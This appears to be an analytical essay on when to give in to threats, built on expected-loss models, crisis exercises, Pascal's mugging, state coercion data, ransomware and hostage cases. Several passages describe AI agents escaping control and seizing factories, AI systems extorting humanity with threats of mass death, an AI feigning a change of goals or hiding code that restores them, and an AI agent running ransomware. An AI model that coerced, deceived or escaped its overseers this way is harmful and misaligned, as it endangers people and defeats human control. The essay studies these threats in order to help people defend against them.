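Baumann considers a version of this question in which Alice's button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 of Bob's money. He thinks the effect depends on whether the ten can still act together.

Suppose a target of Alice's threats splits into ten smaller targets, dividing its money among them. If they can't coordinate, Alice can threaten them one at a time without fear of retaliation from the others, so splitting up has made things worse for them. Baumann suggests that ransomware may work like this. If they coordinate perfectly, Alice has less to gain from threatening any one of them, because each has less money, but she still faces retaliation from all ten.

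She could also threaten all ten at once. Each would be tempted to refuse and hope that the others paid, and would worry about paying and being harmed anyway because somebody else had refused. Baumann thinks this might make extortion harder, and that Bob might even benefit from dividing himself into many agents, if he could. He isn't confident, and says that joining together may be the better strategy.

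In the ten-state example, a threat that needs seven states to comply may fail against a divided population, because seven may never agree to comply. This protects the states only if the threatener can foresee the failure and would lose something by carrying out the threat. A far stronger threatener may lose almost nothing, and then the states lose 100 instead of 14 because they couldn't agree. Joining together lets the states find the less damaging settlement and organise retaliation, but the threatener can then get what it wants by persuading or frightening whoever speaks for the group.

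Baumann also points out that a threat may affect people other than its intended target. If powerful states also care about what the threatener proposes to destroy, they have a reason to retaliate too. A threatener would therefore prefer to threaten something that matters a great deal to one state and very little to the rest.

### What happened in crisis exercises

Several organisations have asked officials and analysts to act out an AI emergency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise closest to this subject, a two-hour one that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the senior committee that advises the president on national security.

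In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

The players' responses depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI system, they wanted China's help to shut down networks quickly. They could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. A capable adversary could exploit this by making its attack look like the work of a rival state.

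Once they knew the cause, players in all four runs wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how. They had no rules for dealing with such an opponent and thought international cooperation would be hard to arrange in time. They suggested setting up a back channel to China in advance. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks that any joint response would need.

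The agents in Smith and colleagues' exercise never communicated or demanded anything, so the exercise doesn't show whether the players would have given in to a threat. All the players were also deciding for a single country. They struggled to find out what was happening and to get others to help, and a threat with a deadline would make both harder.

European officials had similar trouble with a different scenario. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on exercises they ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the company that made it. The officials spent time debating whether they were in a crisis. They could not independently assess the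 model, so they had to rely on what the company told them. International negotiations were too slow to help.

The officials asked for thresholds, agreed in advance, for when an incident becomes a national crisis. To set them for loss of control, governments would first have to agree on what counts as loss of control. Apollo Research reviewed 130 works on the subject and found that some definitions include failures that already happen, while others cover only highly advanced systems.

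### Who may decide for everyone

A government that gives in to a threat may shift most of the harm onto other people. Suppose a threatener will inflict a harm of 10 on one of ten states unless it hands over some computing power. The computing power is worth 2 to that state, but handing it over would strengthen the threatener enough that all ten states would each lose another 3 later. The threatened state loses 5 by complying and 10 by refusing, so it complies. The ten states together then lose 32, but would have lost only 10 if it had refused.

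If the state refused, the other nine would together avoid losing 27, so they could compensate it for the extra 5 it would lose by refusing. They would have to agree on this before the threat arrived, and the threatened state would have to trust them to keep the agreement. Compensation is also much less convincing when the harm is mass death, because the people who die can't receive it. Still, the example gives a reason not to let any single state make concessions that increase the threatener's power. The countries that have fallen behind in Shulman's scenario would be making this kind of concession.

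Refusing a demand can also harm people who had no say, as when four of the ten states block a settlement. Giving every state a veto over concessions lets the most stubborn government expose everyone to the threatened harm. A majority vote avoids that, but it lets seven states accept terms that also bind the other three.

Leaders also have their own interests, and a president whose life is in danger may give her own death far more weight than her citizens would. One remedy is to have someone else make the decision when a threat targets the leader personally, as long as the threatener can't easily reach the replacement too.

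Companies may be the first to receive a demand, because they own most of the data centres and have the best information about their models. In the RAND exercise, the players needed companies' help even to shut down dangerous machines. A company that negotiated privately could concede something on behalf of people who didn't know there was a threat. Players in two runs also discussed what ordinary citizens should do. Some wanted them to destroy infected machines, but others feared they would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

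The need to decide quickly makes all of this harder. A small committee can act fast, but the threatener then needs to deceive, bribe or frighten only a few people. A parliament is harder to capture but may be too slow. One option is to divide decisions by how easily they can be reversed. A few officials could have authority to isolate suspect data centres and strengthen defences, which the players in Smith and colleagues' study thought worth doing whoever was responsible. Handing over data centres, weapons or control of a network is much harder to undo, so it should need wider approval, even if the threatener's deadline passes in the meantime.

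## Whether the threat is real

Whoever makes the decision has to estimate p_r, the probability that the harm will follow a refusal. It is the product of two other probabilities:

**p_r = P(the threatener can do it) × P(it would do it after a refusal, if it can).**

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 40% chance that Alice's button works, and a 50% chance that she would press a working button if he refused. Then p_r is 20%. This is above the 10% threshold for paying if he trusts her to leave him alone afterwards, but below the 30% threshold if he expects broken promises and later demands.

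Evidence about one of these probabilities often doesn't help estimate the other. Film of a working weapon doesn't show whether its owner would use it. But p_r can't be higher than the chance that the capability exists, so if Bob thinks the button has only a 15% chance of working and his threshold is 30%, he can refuse without considering Alice's motives.

### Demonstrations and fakes

A threatener's own word is weak evidence that a threat is real, because a bluffer would say the same thing. In Fearon's model, a state that can announce what it would fight over without risking anything gains nothing by announcing it. Its rival expects it to exaggerate and so makes the same demand whatever it announces. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some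 blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin, although it was true. An informative signal must be one that a weaker or less determined party might not want to send, such as mobilising an army at the risk of starting a war.

A demonstration is more useful the harder it is for a bluffer to fake. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a threatener can shut down the national power grid. The threatener then appears to black out one city. A genuine threatener would manage this 90% of the time, and a bluffer could fake it 30% of the time.

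Imagine 1,000 cases like this. In 200 of them the threatener is genuine, and 180 of those produce a blackout. The other 800 are bluffers, and 240 of those produce one too. The chance that a threatener who produces a blackout is genuine is therefore 180 out of 420, or about 43%. As a formula, this is

**(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43.**

If bluffers could fake the blackout 80% of the time, 640 of them would produce one. The chance that the threat was real would then be only 180 out of 820, or about 22%, so the government would have learned almost nothing from the blackout.

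| How often a bluffer can fake the demonstration | Chance the threatener is genuine after a demonstration | Chance after no demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 2% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 80% | 22% | 11% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

Skill at deception therefore weakens the threatener's own evidence. An AI system that can forge any video, voice or sensor reading will struggle to prove anything with such evidence, even when it is telling the truth. But a system that can forge the readings from every power station has probably already got far into the grid, so a government that discovers the forgery might reasonably raise its original 20% estimate.

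Repeating the demonstration helps only if a bluffer would have to fake each one separately. A second, independent blackout raises the probability that the threat is real from 43% to 69%. If the same trick would produce both blackouts, the probability stays at 43%.

The target can learn more by choosing the test. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) warns that criminals alter photos from social media and send them to relatives as proof that they are holding someone. The relatives learn little from a photo the criminal picked. According to TechRadar's *FBI warns of kidnapping scams as hackers turn to AI*, the advice is to agree on a family code word beforehand and to check on the supposed victim before paying. A bluffer will rarely know the code word, which moves the relatives to the top row of the table. A government could similarly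 name the time and place of a blackout for the threatener to cause, perhaps with an AI advisor's help in designing the test. But this may mean asking the threatener to hurt somebody, and any test is of little use if the threatener controls the instruments that record the result.

A threatener can also carry out part of the threat, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists as one way to show commitment. Suppose Alice destroys $1,000 of Bob's money and threatens the remaining $9,000. Bob cannot get the $1,000 back, so losing it should affect his decision only as evidence about whether Alice will destroy the rest if he refuses. If it raises his estimate of that probability from 5% to 40%, his expected cost of refusing rises from $450 to $3,600.

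This method doesn't work for a threat that the threatener can carry out only in the distant future, after the dispute is over. It also provides only weak evidence about harms of a very different size. The AI systems in Shulman's scenario claim to be able to kill most of the world's population, but they can only demonstrate something smaller, so governments have to guess whether they could carry out the full threat. A threatener that does a small harm when it loses little by doing so might still be unwilling to do a large one if it would lose a lot.

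### Why a strong party may hide its means

Some weapons stop working once the enemy knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American methods for tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States hid its success because the Soviets might respond by making their submarines quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

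The owner of such a weapon has three unattractive choices. It can keep the weapon secret, but then nobody fears it. It can announce the weapon without proof and probably not be believed. Or it can demonstrate the weapon and help the enemy defeat it. Sometimes it can avoid this problem by showing what the weapon does without revealing how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently giving them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth aircraft.

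*Conceal or Reveal*, a later article by the same two authors, finds that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if it can be duplicated and the adversary may not be able to counter it. Partial disclosure can also make rivals waste money defending against something they don't fully understand, as Mahnken points out in *Selective Disclosure*.

A target should therefore be careful about treating the lack of a demonstration as proof of a bluff. A genuine threatener with good reason to hide its methods might demonstrate them only 40% of the time instead of 90%. In the power grid example, where bluffers fake a blackout 30% of the time, the lack of a demonstration would then lower the government's estimate of the probability that the threat is real from 20% to 18%, rather than to 3%.

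How much a threatener needs to hide its capabilities depends on how far ahead it is. If the target could do nothing with the information, the threatener loses little by revealing it, so reluctance to demonstrate them is more suspicious. An AI system that still runs in data centres controlled by people is in a much weaker position, because demonstrating what it can do would alert them to a hostile system and give them some idea where to look.

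### Whether the threatener would go through with it

The most common reason to carry out a threat after a refusal is to influence later targets. Suppose Alice expects to demand $1,000 from each of ten other people, and pressing the button now would make each of them 10 percentage points more likely to pay. Pressing it is then worth $1,000 to her and costs her $500, so she presses it. With only four later targets, pressing it would be worth $400, which is less than it costs, so she wouldn't press it.

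*Conditional Recall* (2025), which reviews research on commitment, finds that reputation gives a threatener reason to follow through only if later targets learn accurately what happened and the threatener is patient enough to wait for the benefit. A threatener therefore has less reason to carry out a threat made in secret. Baumann notes that a party known for carrying out threats may look ruthless and frighten others into giving in, but it also loses chances to trade and cooperate. He expects the overall effect to be bad for the threatener in most cases, though he isn't confident.

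A wider gap in capability can make a threat more or less likely to be real. The more capable side may be able to carry out the threat with almost no effort or risk, so a small benefit would be enough reason to do it. But the benefit may also shrink, because a system that threatens all of humanity at once has few later targets to impress, and one that can take what it wants doesn't need a reputation for toughness. If the system would gain by destroying the target in any case, the probability that it acts after a refusal (p_r) is high, but the probability that it acts after compliance (p_c) is probably high too, so complying achieves little.

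A threatener can also change its own motives. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss an AI system that rewrites its goals so that it would hate to break its word. Carrying out a threat after a refusal would be a waste by its old goals, but backing down would be worse by its new ones. The system would make this change only if it expected to do better by its old goals, which requires that others can see at least part of its goals and that the system cares how they treat it. An AI system far more powerful than everyone else would not need to make the change.

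Targets should be suspicious of such a change, because the system benefits more from pretending to change its goals than from really changing them. It could even install a hidden program that later restores the old goals. Miller and colleagues also point out that the ability to rewrite goals makes reputation less reliable. A system that has ruined its reputation can repair it by visibly changing its goals again, so it has less to lose by breaking its word.

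### Automatic devices

The most direct way to make a threat believable is to have a machine carry it out. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, since they can act on conditions too complicated to write easily into a contract. This ability helps two parties trust each other's promises, but it also makes extortion easier. Hammond and colleagues expect that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if people can attach credible threats to complicated demands. Ransomware would also work better if attackers could bind themselves to restore the files after payment.

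The Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Such a system makes retaliation more certain, but it also leaves little chance to stop a mistake. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system and decided to trust it.

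Hammond and colleagues argue that some threats may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives threateners a perverse incentive to remove humans from the decision. They suggest keeping people involved in high-stakes decisions and restricting which commitments AI agents may make. Rules like these would bind law-abiding governments and companies more than criminals or an AI system that had escaped human control.

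An automatic device makes the harm more likely to follow a refusal, but it can also go off after the target has complied. If it always fires after a refusal and fires by mistake 20% of the time after compliance, refusing raises the chance of harm by 80 percentage points (p_r − p_c).

The target also has to believe that the commitment device exists and cannot be switched off. In principle, two computer programs could settle this by reading each other's code before they act. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises work showing that agents who can simulate each other can sometimes cooperate where they otherwise wouldn't, but that simulation can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible. *Conditional Recall* notes that code is poor evidence if the other side can't inspect all of it or if its owner can change it afterwards. People facing a much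 more capable AI system would have both problems, since they may not understand the code and may not know which copy is running. A device simple enough for them to check, such as a deposit held by someone they trust, would be more convincing.

### Enormous threats with tiny probabilities

The inequality multiplies probability by harm, so a big enough H can make up for any p_r above zero. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an extreme example, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he isn't paid.

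The arrows are a compact way of writing huge numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger.

Nearly everyone would keep the five dollars, but it is hard to say why. Yudkowsky considered a reasoner that assigns probabilities by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. Each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, but a slightly longer description can specify a vastly greater harm. If adding another arrow took 10 bits, it would make the claim about 1,000 times less likely, while increasing the number of victims by a factor too large to write down.

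In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun makes a promise instead of a threat. He offers his victim, Pascal, 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them as promised. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over. Bostrom's version doesn't rely on infinite quantities, a common complaint about Pascal's wager.

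Readers of Yudkowsky's post noticed that the stranger might just as easily kill people because he was paid. The probability of this is p_c in the inequality. If p_r and p_c were exactly equal, paying would achieve nothing. But another reader replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake even a minute difference is enough to justify paying.

One way to resist the mugger is to put a limit on how bad any outcome can count. Bostrom's Pascal is vulnerable because his utility function, the scale on which he measures how good or bad outcomes are, has no upper limit. Suppose someone's scale has a limit in both directions, and no outcome counts as worse for her than losing $10 trillion. She would then pay five dollars only if doing so reduced the chance of the worst outcome by more than 1 in 2 trillion. But harms near the limit all count as nearly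 the same. If the limit is low enough to defeat the mugger easily, she may see little difference between a disaster that kills half of humanity and one that kills everyone, and so gamble recklessly with the lives of the half that would survive.

**One response is to assign lower probabilities to larger claims.** If the probability that a stranger can kill N people falls at least as fast as 1/N, the expected number of deaths stops growing. With a probability of 1 in 1,000N, it is never more than a thousandth of a death, whatever number he names. This fits the earlier point that a bluffer can name a larger number as easily as a smaller one. But Yudkowsky worried that such a rule would be a convenient patch with no independent reason to believe it. Applied to explanations that need a lot of computation, it might suggest that distant galaxies are just lights on a painted backdrop. *Pascal's Mugger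 Strikes Again* describes a mugger who gets around a rule against outlandish claims because he relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, instead of magic.

**One option is to ignore very small probabilities.** *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends this, while admitting that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A threatener could also exploit the cut-off. A target that ignores every risk below one in a million will ignore 1,000 separate risks of one in two million, although together they come to about one in 2,000.

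*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) offers a more principled version based on stochastic dominance, which means preferring an option if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. If the victim is already uncertain enough about how good the world will be, this rule supports many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value, but doesn't require her to accept gambles that depend on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme payoffs. It therefore lets her keep her five dollars, though it may not require her to.

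One response is to **refuse such threats as a policy**, because anyone can name a big number, and a person who gives in will soon hear more of them. For threats of a realistic size, this can be reason enough to refuse. Suppose someone threatens to kill all 8 billion people, and a government thinks complying would reduce the risk by one in a million. That saves 8,000 lives on average. If meeting the demand does harm equivalent to losing 100 lives and nothing else follows, the government should comply. But if complying would attract 1,000 bluffers who each extract the same concession, the added harm is equivalent to losing 100,000 lives, and the government should refuse.

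The same argument fails against Yudkowsky's mugger if there is no limit on how bad an outcome can be. D + F can't exceed everything the target could lose by conceding, and 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths outweigh that even at a minuscule probability. A known policy of refusing would discourage muggers who want money, but there is always some chance that a mugger would carry out the threat regardless. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI system might rewrite its goals so that giving in to such threats no longer looked worthwhile. They also admit it is hard to define what the system should refuse. For example, a negotiator who insists on $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 does not.

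## What giving in buys

Even a target who is certain that a threat is real may gain nothing by giving in, because the harm may come anyway or further demands may follow. The threatener therefore has to make the target believe both the threat and an assurance, often unspoken, that the harm won't follow if the target complies. *Arms and Influence* (Schelling, 1966) gives the example "One more step and I shoot". This warning works only if the person facing the gun believes she won't be shot if she stops.

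Suppose Alice presses the button half the time even after Bob pays. If he pays, he loses $1,000 and has a 50% chance of losing his other $9,000, for an average loss of $5,500. If he refuses, he loses p_r × $10,000 on average. He should therefore pay only if p_r exceeds 55%, compared with 10% if he could trust her. The inequality gives 60% because it treats the harm as $10,000 in both cases, but Bob has only $9,000 left to lose after paying. If Alice always presses the button, paying can never leave him better off.

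### Broken promises and later demands

To estimate p_c, the target can start by asking what the threatener would gain from doing the harm after getting its way. Alice would lose $500 by pressing the button, so unless she has some other motive, her assurance is easy to believe. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, says that scholars have tended to assume all assurances work like this. He gives three reasons why they may not, and a remedy for each:

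- The threatener may have several complaints. A government that gives up a weapons programme may find that the same sanctions continue because of some other dispute. The threatener can attach a separate punishment to each demand.
- Somebody else may be able to do the same harm. The threatener can show that it controls the others.
- Conceding may reveal something. A government that hands over secret weapons proves that it had them, which may bring new threats. The threatener can share what it already knows, so that the concession gives nothing away.

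Iraq's leaders had the first of these worries in the 1990s. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that his country could go from 20% to 70% compliance and still have no guarantee against attack.

How much a target gains by giving in also depends on how far ahead it looks. Libya dismantled its nuclear programme after 2003, once the United States had assured Muammar Gaddafi that it would not press for regime change. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his regime.

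F is harder to estimate, because it covers a whole series of possible demands. Suppose a racketeer threatens to burn $10,000 of a shopkeeper's stock unless he pays $1,000 out of his income. If each payment brings another demand of the same size with probability *r*, and the shopkeeper always pays, then

**F = $1,000 × r ÷ (1 − r).**

F is $1,000 if the chance of another demand is 50%, and $9,000 if it is 90%. In the second case, the shopkeeper can expect to pay as much in total as the stock is worth.

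The shopkeeper could stop paying at any point, but his earlier payments would then have gained him only a delay. A delay is valuable if the target can use it better than the threatener can. The shopkeeper might use the delay to move his stock somewhere safe, but in Shulman's scenario it would favour the AI systems.

F can even be negative if conceding leaves the target better able to resist someone else. Treisman (2004) shows in *Rational Appeasement* that the usual argument against appeasement fails when a state has several challengers and limited resources, because conceding to one may save the resources needed to deter the others. He discusses Imperial Britain as a successful example.

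### Why strength weakens a promise

A stronger threatener is more likely to win a fight, so its threats are easier to believe. But it could also win a fight after the target has complied, so its promises of restraint are harder to believe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) therefore argues that a threatener's power gives the target more reason to comply but also more reason to resist, and that theory alone can't show which effect is larger.

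They tested this in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the islands that Japan calls the Senkakus and China calls the Diaoyu. China threatened to confront American forces in the region if the United States refused. Half the versions, assigned at random, gave China the stronger forces in the region, and the other half gave them to the United States. The versions also differed in whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

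Respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to confront American forces if the United States refused (p_r) and if it conceded (p_c). Describing China as stronger raised the credibility of its threat by about 0.4 points and lowered the credibility of its assurance by about 0.2. Describing China as having kept its word to Vietnam raised the credibility of its assurance by about 0.3 points and had no detectable effect on the credibility of its threat.

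On balance, respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China, which is evidence against any simple rule that more power makes threats less effective. But the typical respondent thought China only "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so more power could still make the threat much more believable. Cebul and colleagues point out that the balance could change if the threat were already convincing, because more power would then add little to p_r but could still raise p_c.

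These invented figures show how that could happen with a far stronger adversary:

| Threatener | p_r | p_c | How much complying lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat stronger | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| Much stronger | 90% | 15% | 75 points |
| Overwhelmingly stronger | 99% | 60% | 39 points |

If the harm is 100, the target should give up at most 45 to the weakest of the three threateners, 75 to the middle one and 39 to the strongest, counting later demands. Giving in to the strongest therefore gains the target the least, even though that threatener is the most frightening.

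The survey is limited because its respondents were members of the public imagining themselves as policy advisers, none of them was in danger, and the two factors explained only a small part of the variation in their answers. Still, historical cases suggest that leaders worry about the same thing. When American troops crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao concluded that war with the United States was coming whatever he did, and he dismissed its later promises of restraint. Bismarck had more success at reassuring other states after Prussia defeated Austria. He took no Austrian territory and later signed treaties that calmed Germany's neighbours for years.

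Pauly describes a related problem, the "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a threatener takes to make its threat more believable tend to make its promise less believable. He also finds that American officials pay far more attention to threats than to assurances. Since 1987, US national security strategies have contained an average of 13 times as many threats as assurances.

### Threats between states since 1918

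The best-known figures on strong states come from Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011). A compellent threat is meant to make the target change something, whereas a deterrent threat is meant to keep it from doing so. Sechser collected 210 cases in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another make a material change, such as withdrawing from territory, and backed the demand with a threat of force. He left out threats made during wars and threats against rebels or terrorists.

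The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4%. Sechser counted partial compliance as failure in these comparisons.

| Threats in which the challenger | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Did not | 47 | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons and the target had none | 33 | 18.2% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Mobilised troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
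| Made no show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

Stronger states did worse by both measures of strength. In the last two rows, by contrast, threats succeeded far more often when the challenger did something to make them convincing.

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) attributes the failures to the target's concern for its reputation. A state that gives in may look like an easy victim, so it demands compensation for that risk. A challenger that understands this can ask for less or offer something in return. Sechser argues that militarily strong challengers are more likely to underestimate the damage to the target's reputation, and so offer too little. His main example is Finland's refusal of Stalin's demands in 1939.

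To put numbers in the inequality, suppose complying would save Finland an expected loss of 20, and the islands are worth 5 to it. If Stalin thinks F is 10, he expects the Finns to accept, because 20 is more than 15. If F is really 25, they refuse, because 20 is less than 30, and Stalin would have to offer them more than 10 in compensation to change their minds.

Cebul and colleagues accept that targets fear later demands but doubt that they refuse in order to look tough. They think a target refuses because it expects more demands whether or not it concedes, and would rather keep what it has in the meantime. What a target should do depends on which explanation is right. If conceding invites later demands, F is high and refusing now may prevent them. But if the demands are coming anyway, refusing won't prevent them, and the target should ask how long it can keep what it has.

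*Introduction for Coercion, Survival, and War* puts more blame on the demands themselves. Powerful states sometimes demand things that would endanger the target's survival, and D alone may then exceed anything the threat could take away.

There are also reasons to doubt that strength causes threats to fail. Sechser warns that his figures are simple correlations. A state that would give in to a much stronger neighbour may do so before anyone makes an explicit threat, so the data omit such cases. Strong states may also demand more. And the data include ultimatums from leaders who may have intended to attack regardless, as some writers believe the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Beardsley and Asal, who studied international crises more broadly, found that states with nuclear superiority won more often.

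The figures are still evidence against the idea that a weaker party always gives in. They have limited relevance to threats from a superintelligence, because almost all the targets could expect to survive a defeat in some form.

### Paying for data

Ransomware gangs encrypt their victims' files and demand money for the key. They have a better reason than Alice to keep their word, because they make the same demand of many victims, and victims have little reason to pay a gang known for leaving files locked.

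This incentive seems to work only some of the time. The insurer Hiscox's 2025 *Cyber Readiness Report* found that about 60% of the smaller companies that had paid a ransom recovered all or part of their data. In about 31% of cases, the criminals asked for more money. The recovery rate suggests that p_c is high, and the rate of further demands suggests that F is too.

Neither is enough to decide whether a company should pay, because it might also recover without paying. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of restoring its files from backups and a 60% chance if it pays. Paying raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the ransom and any later demands total less than a fifth of what the data is worth.

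Many gangs now also steal a copy of the data and threaten to publish it. Paying to prevent publication buys a much weaker assurance, since a gang can't prove that it has deleted every copy. When British police and their partners seized the LockBit gang's servers in 2024, they found data belonging to victims who had already paid.

The same year, the American company UnitedHealth paid $22 million after an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare. The leaders of the BlackCat gang apparently kept the money instead of sharing it with the hacker who carried out the attack. Another gang, RansomHub, then demanded a second payment for the same data. This was Pauly's problem of the second threatener, and UnitedHealth could do little about it.

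A threatener may also be unable to keep its promise. In late June 2026 an attacker used an AI agent to break into a victim's systems, steal passwords and other credentials, and encrypt a database. The security firm Sysdig, which reported the attack, calls the attacker JadePuffer. According to Forkast, the agent displayed the encryption key in its output but never stored it or sent it to the attacker, so paying could not have restored the data. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note was a standard example from developers' documentation. Sysdig thinks the agent probably reproduced it from its training data, though the attacker may have supplied it as a placeholder.

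The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) reports Sysdig's claim that an AI agent had, for the first time, run a ransomware attack from start to finish. But a human chose the target and set up the attack, and CyberScoop noted that the agent did not carry out every step. Scholes's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) reports an analyst's view that an apparently unskilled human was still directing the agent.

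For the JadePuffer victim, p_c was 100%, even if nobody planned a betrayal. Before paying, victims can protect themselves by asking the attacker to decrypt a sample file, just as a family might ask for proof that a hostage is alive. Such tests could become more important if AI agents let unskilled criminals make threats they don't know how to call off.

### Paying for hostages

Paying ransoms often saves hostages. New America, a research organisation in Washington, reported in 2017 that 81% of European hostages held by jihadist groups had gone free, compared with 25% of Americans. Several European governments were widely believed to pay ransoms, while the United States refused to make concessions. This 56-point gap is only a rough guide to p_r − p_c, since some groups may have valued American hostages more for propaganda than for money.

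Researchers disagree about how concessions affect later kidnappings. *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, a 2016 paper by Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler, sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions and looked for changes in the rate of kidnapping. The researchers estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group.

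In a 2018 paper for RAND, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Brian Jenkins found little evidence that the policy does. Good evidence is scarce, partly because governments that pay ransoms usually deny it. Kidnappers may also take whoever is within reach and learn the hostage's nationality afterwards.

Both findings could be true. A ransom pays for more kidnappings, but the next victims may come from any country. Suppose each ransom leads to half an extra kidnapping on average, and one in ten potential victims is French. A French government that cared only about its own citizens would count 0.05 extra kidnappings towards F and would probably pay. Governments acting together would count the full 0.5. France's refusal would mostly protect people from other countries, so comparing French citizens with everyone else might show no benefit.

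### Bans on paying

A law against paying takes the decision away from victims who consider only their own losses. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransomware gangs. The ban would cover hospitals, local councils and schools. Other businesses would have to tell the government before paying, so that officials could advise them and warn them if the payment might break sanctions law.

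North Carolina and Florida forbid public agencies to pay ransoms. Australia allows ransom payments, but since May 2025 it has required businesses above a certain size to report them within 72 hours.

A ban on ransom payments by public bodies is meant to make attacks unprofitable, so attackers have to know about it and believe that the authorities will enforce it. They may turn instead to private companies that can still pay. If they attack public bodies anyway, the ban leaves people exposed to the full harm. In 2024 RansomHub published records stolen from the Florida Department of Health, which could not legally pay.

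A ban on payments would not have discouraged JadePuffer's agent if, as Sysdig suspects, the agent invented the payment address. Nor would a ban discourage an adversary that wanted computing power or policy changes instead of money, unless the law covered those concessions too.

### Making a stronger party's promise reliable

A gang that needs future customers has some reason to keep its word, but a party far more powerful than everyone else needs another way to convince others that it will. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could prevent a pre-emptive attack by persuading rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. People who receive a promise from a powerful AI system would have much the same difficulty as those states in deciding whether to believe it.

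Suppose that after Bob pays his $1,000, Alice could seize his other $9,000 at no cost. She gains $1,000 if she honors the deal and $10,000 if she breaks it.

**Spending money to show good faith.** Alice could burn $500 in front of Bob before he pays. But the treacherous Alice would burn it too, since she stands to gain more from winning his trust. For the same reason, Patell and Guest think money a state spends regardless of what it does later is a poor way to show restraint.

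**Accepting a penalty for betrayal.** Alice could again leave a deposit with a third party, this time losing it if she seizes Bob's money. This changes her incentives only if the deposit exceeds $9,000. The more she could gain by breaking her word, the larger it has to be. A state that expects AI to make it enormously rich may hardly notice losing a sum that looks huge today. Damage to its reputation might not hurt much either, if it no longer needed other countries. Patell and Guest also point out that leaders can be replaced or change their minds, so an honest promise today may not bind whoever holds power later.

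**Giving up the ability.** Alice could destroy the button and anything else that would let her take the money. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Its great advantage is that Bob doesn't need to know anything about her motives.

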